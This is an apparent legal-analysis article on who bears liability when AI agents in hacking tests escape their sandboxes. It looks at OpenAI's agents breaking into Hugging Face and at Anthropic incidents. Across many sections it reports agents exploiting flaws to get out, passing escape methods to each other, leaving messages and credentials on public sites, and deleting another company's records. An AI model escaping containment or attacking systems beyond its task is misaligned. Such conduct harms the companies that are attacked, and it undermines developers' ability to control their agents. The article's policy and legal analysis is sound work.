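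In July, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to "release the traces from the 'rogue' agents", meaning the records of what they did, so that researchers everywhere could study them. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that OpenAI had publicly committed to neither.

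Hugging Face decided not to sue. Delangue said the company lacked the resources, though he also called the attack a crime, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026). He wanted $100 million for a wider community, so the figure does not look like an estimate of the company's losses. A court would normally award Hugging Face only the losses it could prove.

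A careless engineering mistake is one of the most common reasons a company legally has to pay, while the victim of an attack that nobody could have foreseen might get nothing. The Next Web argues nearly the opposite. It says the demand makes sense only if the attack was the first of its kind, and that OpenAI would owe an apology instead of a fund if an engineer had misconfigured the sandbox.

By not suing, Hugging Face also gave up its best legal way to get the traces. The law firm Steptoe says the federal rule on handing over documents in a lawsuit could cover the notes that agents wrote to each other. But a plaintiff might get them under a confidentiality order, which would not give Delangue the public release he wanted.

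Releasing the full traces would be a mistake, because they contain working attack methods and stolen credentials. OpenAI would also give competitors a detailed record of how an unreleased model behaves. These are good reasons to edit the traces, but not to withhold all of them. Anthropic published one of its own transcripts in full. As the victim, Hugging Face has a stronger claim to see OpenAI's traces than the general public does.

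### Flaws that nobody has fixed yet

Security researchers normally report a flaw privately to the software's maker and publish the details once the maker has had time to fix it. This is called coordinated disclosure. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, generally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw, but only seven if attackers are already using it.

OpenAI followed the private-reporting part of this practice. It told JFrog about one flaw on 6 July, the day after OpenAI staff found that agents had taken over the package server. The agents then got out through another flaw. OpenAI said in a statement on 21 July that it had reported that flaw too, but it did not name the product until 28 July.

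A flaw that an agent has used to attack a real company should get the shorter deadline, even if the attack was unintended. OpenAI's agents had shared their methods with each other and left files on public websites, where anyone might have found them, so other customers running the same software needed a fix quickly.

From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to report an actively exploited flaw in their products within 24 hours of learning about it. But the Act defines active exploitation as the work of a "malicious actor", and a software maker could argue that an agent trying to pass its developer's test is not one.

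### Describing who did it

In its first statement, OpenAI wrote that "the models identified and chained vulnerabilities" and were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the models escaped "because someone left the door open", and that OpenAI's wording turned this failure of its controls into an advertisement for its models. In her view, the wording also steers legislators towards kill switches for dangerous machines and away from ordinary remedies such as audits and liability rules.

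This was a useful corrective in July, but the technical report later showed that the agents had found flaws JFrog did not know about, which is harder than using access that was left open. Klonick was right that OpenAI's decisions mattered, since it chose to run the test without its usual filters and let it continue after an alert in June.

Cameron writes that "zero-day", the term for a flaw unknown to the software's maker, fits the case of JFrog's software. He adds that Hugging Face never used the term for its own flaws, and that it was not yet clear whether the agents had discovered something new there or exploited a known feature. "Zero-day" is also the more impressive description, which helps OpenAI sell its security products.

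In August OpenAI warned of agents that take "dangerous actions that no human directed". That description fits the break-in, but people did direct the test. Anthropic said its model "was mistakenly connected to the open internet", which describes a mistake without identifying who made it.

A more useful account would say which people made each important decision and what the agents then did. An account of the Hugging Face incident could begin: "We ran a hacking test without our usual filters and did not monitor the agents' reasoning. They broke out through flaws we did not know about and attacked another company." A company's lawyers might dislike this because a plaintiff can usually use a company's own statements against it. But if a softened account misleads people about safety, it can be grounds for a separate claim.

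### Does the fear of lawsuits discourage candour?

A frank account of a failure helps plaintiffs, and even a reassuring announcement can. Cameron notes that OpenAI said in its first statement that such incidents were likely to become more common, which would make it harder to call the next one unforeseeable. If companies respond by disclosing less, everyone loses useful warnings, like the one that prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

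One reply is that secrets come out anyway. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew about its own part in it, and outsiders found the DseWiki messages on the open web. OpenAI then had to explain its silence as well as the incident. This reply is persuasive for attacks that leave public traces, but less so for Anthropic's cases, where the first victims the company contacted had noticed nothing. Silence in such cases might well have prevented a lawsuit by keeping the victims unaware of their losses.

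In the early 2000s the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that lawsuits fell afterwards. The study could not show that the programme caused the fall, and a patient may trust a doctor more than a hacked company trusts an AI developer. Still, the result suggests that an admission is more likely to prevent a lawsuit when it comes with an offer of compensation.

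The law can also protect some kinds of candour without taking away a victim's claim. Federal courts already stop plaintiffs from using later safety improvements as proof of negligence, so a developer can announce better monitoring without admitting that the old monitoring was careless. In aviation, regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations, but the waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could protect reports of near misses, but it should not excuse a developer from telling someone that its agent has taken their data.

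### Employees who speak out

SB 53 bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against employees who report dangers, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employees must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports.

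Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualified for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The law might not have protected an engineer who thought OpenAI should disclose the DseWiki incident. The engineer might not have had a risk-management job, and would have struggled to describe messages on a dormant wiki as a catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not protect employees who talk to journalists, which is how the public learned that OpenAI already knew.

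A broader California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government or a supervisor, but it is of little help if the company's silence was legal. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. They protect contractors as well as employees, and sometimes people who go to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. An engineer employed in San Francisco probably could not rely on the EU rules.

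### Outside researchers

The people who found the DseWiki messages had no special access to OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx (who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale), Cormac Slade Byrd and two colleagues asked an AI model which kinds of website an agent might be able to write to, then searched those sites. They linked the messages to OpenAI through the agents' user names, server logs and repeated visits by OpenAI employees. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how others soon joined the search, and Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found more affected sites within days.

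Reading public web pages carries little legal risk in the United States. The risk is greater if a researcher tries a password that an agent has posted, or downloads private data that the agent has copied to a public site. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the CFAA, the main federal hacking law. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. Developers could remove much of the remaining risk by promising not to sue researchers or close their accounts for investigating an agent's behaviour in good faith.

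Researchers have to decide whether to warn the developer before they publish. The Nightingale team and Reuters refused OpenAI's request to see the report in advance, which is understandable because OpenAI had reportedly kept the incident quiet for weeks. But the team published the agents' messages, which included a method for getting around OpenAI's network restrictions. A private warning about that method a few days earlier would have given OpenAI time to block it without any control over the story.

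## When the developer is liable for carelessness

A company harmed by someone else's AI agent will probably first consider suing for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Soon after the Hugging Face break-in, Zick (2026) argued in *When AI Becomes The Hacker* that negligence may fit such cases better than federal hacking law. Nobody at OpenAI meant to hack anyone, but the company chose to switch off its models' safety filters in an environment that failed to contain the models. Ramakrishnan (2026) goes further in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, arguing that negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs outside contract) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law.

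The plaintiff must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. No court seems to have applied these rules to an agent's break-in yet, but most of them are old and fairly settled. They vary by state, and California's matter most here because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there.

### The duty to strangers

Duty is the easiest element of negligence to prove, at least when an agent damages property. California law requires everyone to take ordinary care not to injure other people or their property, including strangers. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, but it would have owed the same duty without that relationship.

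The duty also covers models that a developer never sells. Product liability law mostly concerns goods that someone has sold or distributed, so it might not cover the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Ramakrishnan considers this broader coverage one of negligence's main advantages.

A developer still has a duty of care when its safety tests benefit the public, though a court can consider that benefit when deciding how much care was reasonable. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) rejects a similar public-benefit argument for companies that give their models away, comparing it to the discredited idea that charities are immune from lawsuits. The same reasoning applies to safety tests.

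### What the developer had to foresee

A plaintiff has to show that the kind of harm was foreseeable, but not the exact sequence of events. For Hugging Face, it would be enough to show that a reasonable developer would have expected agents with these skills to escape and break into someone's systems.

Liability for carelessness depends on what the developer knew, or should have known, when it acted. OpenAI had warning signs in May, so it would struggle to claim that what happened in July was a surprise. Anthropic has a somewhat better excuse for its January break-in, which happened before any of the publicity. Since 21 July 2026, however, any developer that follows the news has known that agents in a security test can escape and attack a real company, and later disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google showed that OpenAI's case was not isolated. A developer whose agents did the same in 2027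 could hardly claim to be surprised, even if it had never had an incident of its own.

Plaintiffs also quote developers' much broader warnings about AI. In November, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Such statements would be weak evidence in a negligence case about a sandbox, because an engineer can't work out from a prediction of global catastrophe which server to isolate. A record from May of an agent on the open internet is more useful because it does allow an engineer to identify the server.

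In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, said that accountability will depend on what the companies knew and what guardrails they had. He compared a careless developer to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison is slightly off because a tiger's owner is usually liable even if the cage was properly locked, whereas under negligence, an owner who took reasonable care would not be liable.

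OpenAI has called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented", but it might not use that as a defence in court. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had answered a lawsuit over dangerous model behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The developers that were sued argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

### How careful is careful enough?

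A defendant that did what its competitors do has useful evidence of reasonable care. OpenAI could point out that Anthropic also tested models without their usual filters, and that a British government institute normally left the internet connection on. But following industry custom is not a complete defence. In a 1932 case about the tugboat *T.J. Hooper*, a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for not having working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, although most of the industry had not adopted them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. Courts should give little weight to custom in frontier AI, because the industry is young and has only a few companies, several of which had break-ins within the same year.

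OpenAI's own practices set a tougher standard. It was already monitoring most of its internal coding agents, so it can't easily argue that monitoring agents in a hacking test was impractical.

Courts might also judge a developer's care against its published safety framework. California courts let a jury treat a company's breach of its own safety rules as evidence of carelessness, though not as conclusive proof. This puts a company with ambitious rules at a disadvantage to one with vague rules. SB 53 solves only part of this problem, because developers write their own frameworks.

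A developer may be liable for carelessness even if it fully follows its own safety framework. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, but required them during development only for models at the next level, "Critical". A developer could follow such a rule and still run a dangerous test carelessly.

Other public assurances can also count. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it conducted experimental testing under strict control and constant oversight. If the state proves that OpenAI said this, a jury may wonder why nobody was monitoring the agents' written reasoning.

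### The Hand formula

The same Judge Hand proposed a cost-benefit test in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A precaution is required if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose that isolating a test completely would cost $2 million and would prevent any break-in. All the figures in this table are invented.

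| Chance of a break-in without isolation | Possible loss | Expected loss | Is the $2 million precaution required? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | $40 million | $1.2 million | No |
| 10%, after a first incident | $40 million | $4 million | Yes |
| 3% | $400 million | $12 million | Yes |

If a break-in could cause a $40 million loss, isolation is worthwhile once the chance of a break-in exceeds 5%. A first incident can therefore change whether omitting isolation counts as careless, even if the test, the sandbox and the price of isolation stay the same, because it changes the probability of a break-in that a reasonable developer would assign.

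Most precautions only reduce a risk, so their value should be calculated from the reduction in probability. If isolation cut the chance of harm from 10% to 5%, it would save $2 million on average, which would only equal its cost. But even if a developer may reasonably skip isolation, it can still be careless for skipping a cheap precaution. Having an engineer check that the internet connection is closed might cost $20,000. If the risk were 3%, the check would be worth doing even if it removed only a sixtieth of that risk.

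The risk of an escape also depends on the number of runs. If each run has a one-in-10,000 chance of escape, the chance of at least one escape across 1,200 independent runs is about 11%. OpenAI's agents were not independent, because those that found a way out told the others.

Nobody knows the probability or the loss. Developers have only a handful of known break-ins to go on, from models that they replace every few months, and the loss could range from a morning spent changing passwords to the destruction of a hospital's records. A court only needs to decide whether the probability was above the threshold, but the threshold depends on the loss. If the loss is $400 million, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.5%, and two honest experts could easily disagree about the loss by that much.

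The formula also depends on an estimate of the probability of harm, which a developer can keep low by not looking for problems. Under negligence law, however, a reasonable developer investigates warning signs. For OpenAI, the alert of 27 June may matter more than any calculation, because finding out what the agents were doing would have been a small burden compared with the possible damage.

Jurors seldom see the formula. Under California's standard instruction, they decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. They also know the break-in happened, which tends to make it look more predictable than it was.

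### Causation and the flawed software

The plaintiff must connect its harm to the specific thing the developer did carelessly. Showing that OpenAI was careless and that its agents did the damage isn't enough.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability (liability even where the developer took reasonable care), thinks this requirement will defeat many claims against AI developers. A plaintiff might prove that a developer skipped some safety tests but, because models are so opaque, be unable to show that those tests would have found the fault. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax rules of proof that would otherwise shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. For example, when a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning.

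Causation is easier to prove in a break-in than in Weil's example because the missing precautions were outside the model. OpenAI estimates that its later monitoring would have raised the alarm before the agents breached Hugging Face. The plaintiff has to show only that the harm would probably not have happened with the precautions in place. OpenAI could answer that an alert might have changed nothing, since its staff let the test continue after an alert in June. That is a real argument on causation, but OpenAI would be relying on another of its own failures to excuse the missing monitoring.

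OpenAI might also blame JFrog, whose software contained the flaws that let the agents out. Another party's mistake normally relieves a defendant only if it was unforeseeable. Software flaws are common, and OpenAI ran this test to see how well its models could exploit them. The sandbox was there to prevent a hacking agent from finding a way out. JFrog's part might affect how a court divides the damages, but it would not excuse OpenAI. Anthropic would have similar trouble blaming Irregular for the open connection, because it is foreseeable that two companies setting up a test together might misconfigure it.

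A deliberate crime by another person can sometimes break the chain of causation, so a developer might want to argue that its AI agents are independent wrongdoers. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code (enacted as AB 316) has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability on other grounds.

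### Losses that are only financial

The biggest obstacle for victims of a break-in is probably the kind of loss they suffer. Negligence law readily compensates injuries and damaged property, but purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Courts usually treat this restriction as a limit on the duty of care.

In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied the rule to a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Local businesses sued the gas company for income they lost after thousands of residents moved out. The court rejected their claims because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. One accident can spread financial losses through a whole economy, and judges see no obvious place to cut off liability.

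The company whose records Claude Opus 4.7 deleted has a fairly good claim under this rule, though courts disagree about whether data counts as property. Hugging Face could argue that the agents interfered with its servers. But much of its cost was presumably staff time spent investigating the break-in and replacing credentials, and a judge might well treat that as a purely financial loss. A start-up that lost sales because it stopped using Hugging Face for a week as a precaution would almost certainly recover nothing.

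California allows an exception when the two sides had a special relationship, typically because the defendant was doing something intended to affect the plaintiff. A stranger that an agent happens to attack hardly fits that description. The state's anti-hacking statute lets a victim recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, but only from someone who acted knowingly, so a careless developer might not have to pay it.

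### Proving it when the developer has the logs

The victim must prove carelessness largely from the developer's own records. The victim can demand them once a lawsuit is under way, but first it needs enough facts for a complaint that a judge won't dismiss. Hugging Face could take those facts from OpenAI's technical report and the METR and Redwood investigation. The victim of a less publicized incident might have only its own server logs to support its suspicion.

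The doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that does not normally happen without it, if the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm. OpenAI controlled the models, the test and the sandbox. In Anthropic's cases, Irregular shared control of the test, and the accident alone does not show which company was careless. A patient who had been injured while unconscious faced a similar problem in 1944, and the California Supreme Court let him call on all the doctors and nurses involved to explain their conduct. A company that two AI firms have hacked by mistake could ask for the same treatment.

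The plaintiff would not have to explain how the model works internally. Ramakrishnan points out that in cases about dangerous cars, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, decisions and accident rates. Here, the equivalent evidence would include who approved the restart on 7 July and what they knew.

### What Ramakrishnan would change

Ramakrishnan defends negligence but wants judges to extend it in two ways. The first deals with financial loss. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. A human salesperson would be liable for fraud, but the agent is not a legal person, and the developer owes no duty because the loss is only financial, so nobody has to compensate the customer. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole" and would fix it by borrowing from criminal law and the law of intentional wrongs. Developers would have a duty to take care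 not to release agents that do things the law would forbid a person to do.

Hacking is a clear example, so Hugging Face could claim compensation for its staff's time. The proposed duty refers to "releasing" agents, and OpenAI had not released the prototype. But Ramakrishnan cites the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that the law must cover internal use, and that reasoning applies at least as well to a test.

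The second change would let the jury find the developer careless based solely on a clear malfunction, such as the model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

These are sensible proposals, but judges may not adopt them. A court that would not award shopkeepers compensation for a large gas leak may hesitate to create a new exception for AI. Many crimes also depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, and a court would have to decide what it means for an AI agent to know or intend something when its written reasoning is not always reliable.

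The malfunction rule also fits released products better than tests. Egregious behaviour by a released chatbot suggests that its developer either tested it badly or ignored the results. In a test, the developer may be looking for bad behaviour. A court adapting the rule to tests should therefore infer carelessness from the fact that the behaviour reached someone outside the test.

Weil's more basic objection is that negligence law provides no remedy when no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that going ahead with an activity at all can be careless. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take. This is a good answer in principle, though Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes refuse to second-guess a decision to engage in an activity. Ramakrishnan's answer works well for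 the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI could have postponed the test.

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives better incentives than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. One of the article's invented examples has a developer with $5 billion in assets facing a possible loss of $200 billion. It can buy one of three safety programmes:

| Cost of programme | Remaining chance of disaster | Society's expected loss | Developer's expected loss if liable |
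| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The figures in the last column are small because the developer can't lose more than it has. Under strict liability, moving from the first programme to the second would cost an extra $40 million and save the developer only $25 million, so it wouldn't switch. Under negligence, the second programme might free it from liability altogether, which would save the full $50 million and make the extra $40 million worth spending.

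The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the argument, which is that neither rule makes a developer careful enough about the largest risks. The third programme costs $190 million more than the first. Spending that much to escape an expected loss of $50 million is not worthwhile for the developer, even though the programme would save society $1.8 billion on average.

Ramakrishnan also concedes that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for dangers. A record of known risks can even expose the company to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation when conduct was reckless. Strict liability would not fix this, in Ramakrishnan's view, because evidence that a model causes harm would still be costly to its developer. The article concludes that governments need to oversee testing directly. That seems right, particularly when the tests themselves cause harm, because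 the easiest way for a developer to avoid being sued over a test is not to run it.

### The September lawsuit against OpenAI

Hugging Face chose not to sue, but a nonprofit did. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), based in New York, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). LASST wants a court order and its lawyers' fees, but no damages.

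LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices, rather than for negligence. A negligence claim would have had little hope, since the agents never touched LASST's systems and its only loss was staff time. The alleged unlawful practice is a breach of the state's anti-hacking statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST also calls it unfair for OpenAI to make other people bear the harm from its unsafe decisions.

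A private plaintiff can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST says its staff diverted "dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators, civil society and the public about the attack. That may be enough, since in 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer based on staff time spent responding to the insurer's policy, provided the time was not spent preparing for the lawsuit.

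Knowledge will be harder to prove. The anti-hacking statute applies to someone who "knowingly" gains or causes access without permission. LASST alleges that OpenAI's people caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", and Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes an allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. LASST points to the warning signs from May onwards and to OpenAI's decision to restart the tests in July. These facts would make a strong negligence case, but they don't show that anyone at OpenAI knew at the time that its agents were inside Hugging Face. Section 1714.46, which LASST also cites, stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI knew. The unfairness claim may be stronger because it doesn't depend on the anti-hacking statute.

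The main order that LASST requests would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. California law already forbids that, and the word "knowingly" means the order might not cover another accident. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that an injunction would push OpenAI and its competitors to change how they develop models. Whitmer and the law firm Gerstein Harrow, LASST's co-counsel, are also among the lawyers in the November suit against five developers.

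OpenAI calls LASST's case "completely without merit". There is no public sign of a ruling yet.

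## Liability without proof of carelessness

If OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution and its agents had still broken into Hugging Face, a negligence claim would fail and Hugging Face would bear the loss. Three older parts of American law can make a defendant pay without proof of carelessness. They deal with abnormally dangerous activities, wrongs committed by employees, and defective products.

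The Trump administration has made the subject more urgent by preferring lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But some legal experts doubt that existing product liability and cybersecurity laws are strong enough (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

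### Abnormally dangerous activities

A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for damage from the rubble even if it did everything right. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, describes abnormally dangerous activities as uncommon ones that can create large risks for other people even when done carefully, and he thinks frontier AI development is one of them. Porcaro (2026) made a similar case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, a week after OpenAI's announcement. Porcaro argues that guardrails will always be imperfect, and that strict liability would spare jurors from working out what reasonable care means in cutting-edge research.

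A judge decides whether an activity qualifies. Many courts, including California's, weigh six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow. A plaintiff normally needs several of them but not all six.

| Factor | Hacking test with safeguards removed | Ordinary deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High risk of some harm to people, land or belongings | Probably met if the model can break into real systems | Not met for most uses |
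| Any harm is likely to be great | Uncertain: damage in 2026 was limited, but the next victim could be a hospital | Usually not met |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Doubtful, because the test could run on disconnected machines | Probably met, because filters are imperfect and many agents need the internet |
| The activity is uncommon | Met | Not met |
| The place is unsuitable | Arguably met if the machines have any route to the internet | Not met |
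| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Probably not met | Not met |

A hacking test is therefore the better candidate. There is good evidence of the risk, some of it from before the break-in. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (Voss, 2026) cites the ExploitGym paper of May 2026, which had co-authors from OpenAI. In that study, an earlier model, GPT-5.5, captured 210 flags, but 90 didn't count because it had used a weakness other than the assigned one. When the researchers switched OpenAI's normal filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt to exploit a program.

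The best objection to strict liability concerns the third factor. In 1990, Judge Richard Posner of a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a toxic chemical leak from a railway tank car near Chicago. He reasoned that careful maintenance could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate. A developer could make the same argument about a hacking test, because it could copy the necessary software onto machines with no outside connection and run the test there.

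This argument would probably defeat a strict liability claim over the Hugging Face break-in. But to make it, OpenAI would have to argue that reasonable care would have prevented the accident, and so make the case for its own negligence. Strict liability would matter more if a properly isolated test failed anyway, for example because an agent talked an employee into connecting the machine.

The type of harm is also a problem. The newer *Restatement (Third)* reduces the test to two requirements: the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for injuries and property damage, not stolen data, but thinks they could stretch the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack has physical effects. A court might do that for a hospital whose equipment failed,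 but doing it for a company that had to replace its passwords would be a much bigger step.

Ordinary deployment is almost certainly too common to meet the common-use requirement. Eastland reports that Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines are already using AI agents. A plaintiff could argue that only a few companies develop frontier models, but the electricity example in the newer Restatement weakens that argument. It treats supplying electricity as common because most buildings use it, even though few companies supply it. Giving selected security teams a model without its hacking filters would be a harder case, because that is more like the test than like deploying an office assistant.

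Ramakrishnan also objects to strict liability for released models. A model might teach programming so well that a novice learns enough to steal from a crypto wallet. If the developer had to pay for every misuse, it would be liable for the theft because its model taught well. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually all courts would reject this, and they would be right to. But the objection is about misuse, and nobody asked the agents of 2026 to attack real companies. Strict liability limited to harmful acts that no user requested would avoid most of this problem.

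Strict liability could also encourage riskier releases. When criminals use a model through its developer's servers, there may be proof in the developer's logs, but if the developer has published the model's weights, victims may never discover which model the criminals used. Strict liability and negligence both give the developer a reason to make this evidence harder to find. Under negligence, however, as Ramakrishnan points out, a court can treat a needlessly risky release as careless in itself.

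A legislature could settle the matter by statute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would classify frontier AI as ultrahazardous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill would probably not help victims of break-ins on the scale of those in 2026.

### Treating an agent like an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. Several scholars would extend this rule to AI, so that a developer or user would pay when an AI agent did something for which a person would be liable. Weil also uses the comparison with employers, but according to Voss, he considers a vicarious liability claim unavailable under current law because models are neither people nor employees.

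The idea would appeal to a company like Hugging Face because the law more readily compensates financial losses caused by intentional wrongs, such as hacking by a person. Hugging Face also would not have to show who at OpenAI made a mistake.

Weil gives the example of a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents were more like the rough bouncer, because they were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, though by means it had forbidden. An employer usually can't escape liability merely because an employee broke the rules. In Ramakrishnan's contrasting case, an agent sent to buy party supplies starts an unrelated conversation and defrauds someone. The fraud would probably fall outside the agent's "employment", so the victim would get nothing.

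The main difficulty in applying agency law to AI systems is that it requires an agent to be a person. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law says that a computer program cannot be an agent and treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it. Someone who uses an instrument is normally liable only for their own fault, so an injured party would usually still have to prove negligence.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* identifies a second gap. An employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee has committed a tort, which requires breaking a legal duty. AI agents currently have no legal duties, so they cannot commit torts.

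A legislature could avoid both problems by telling courts to treat the agent as if it were a person for this purpose only. The Institute prefers to give agents actual duties, because comparing them with people may hide important differences. Voss describes another proposal, *The Phantom Agent* by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, which would treat AI systems as agents but not as legal persons, and would attribute their acts to the humans behind them. The "as if" approach seems the simplest, since it would give the model no rights and courts already know what counts as hacking or fraud when a person does it.

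It works less well when the model was allegedly careless. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that tells someone a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model invented the answer, a court might call it negligent. If it relied on a faulty database that the developer supplied, the court would have to ask whether it should have relied on its own developer's data, and the developer's liability should not depend on that question.

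It is also unclear who the employer is, so a statute would have to specify which company pays. In a hacking test, the developer sets the task and runs the agent, so the comparison to an employer is fairly close. After release, a business that uses an agent in its accounts department looks more like the employer, and the developer more like the college that trained the accountant. Ramakrishnan argues that once a developer has published a model's weights, it no longer controls the model and can hardly be its employer.

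### Released models as products

A manufacturer is liable for injuries that its defective product causes. For AI, the most important kinds of defect are an unsafe design and a failure to warn about a danger that the manufacturer knew or could have known about.

Under California's standard jury instruction, the plaintiff has to prove that the product's design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, taking into account how likely and serious the harm was and whether a safer design was feasible. This is similar to the calculation in a negligence case, so product liability is less strict than its reputation, but putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer helps plaintiffs.

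Most private lawsuits that test these rules concern chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbot app, died by suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claim continue. The judge ruled that the app could be a product and that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

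Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son killed himself. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in a way that fostered dependence and failed to warn users about the risk. OpenAI denies responsibility and says Adam already had a mental illness, which raises the question of whether ChatGPT caused his death.

In another case, the estate of a Connecticut woman, Suzanne Adams, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her son's delusions before he killed her. This case is closer to Hugging Face's position because the estate seeks compensation for someone who was not the user. Product liability can protect bystanders, but like negligence, it normally excludes purely financial losses, so the lawsuits over deaths are a poor guide to what a hacked company could recover.

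Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In 2023, a California trial judge held that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims against them go ahead. In 2025, a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product.

Ramakrishnan mainly criticizes product liability for directing jurors to the finished product, when the mistake may lie in how the developer tested or supervised it. If an employee misses a warning that someone is using a model for a cyberattack, the model's design may be sound. Developers also do not design a model's weights in the ordinary sense, because training finds them by trial and error. Asking jurors to imagine "an alternative design" might confuse them when the complaint is that the developer ignored a test result.

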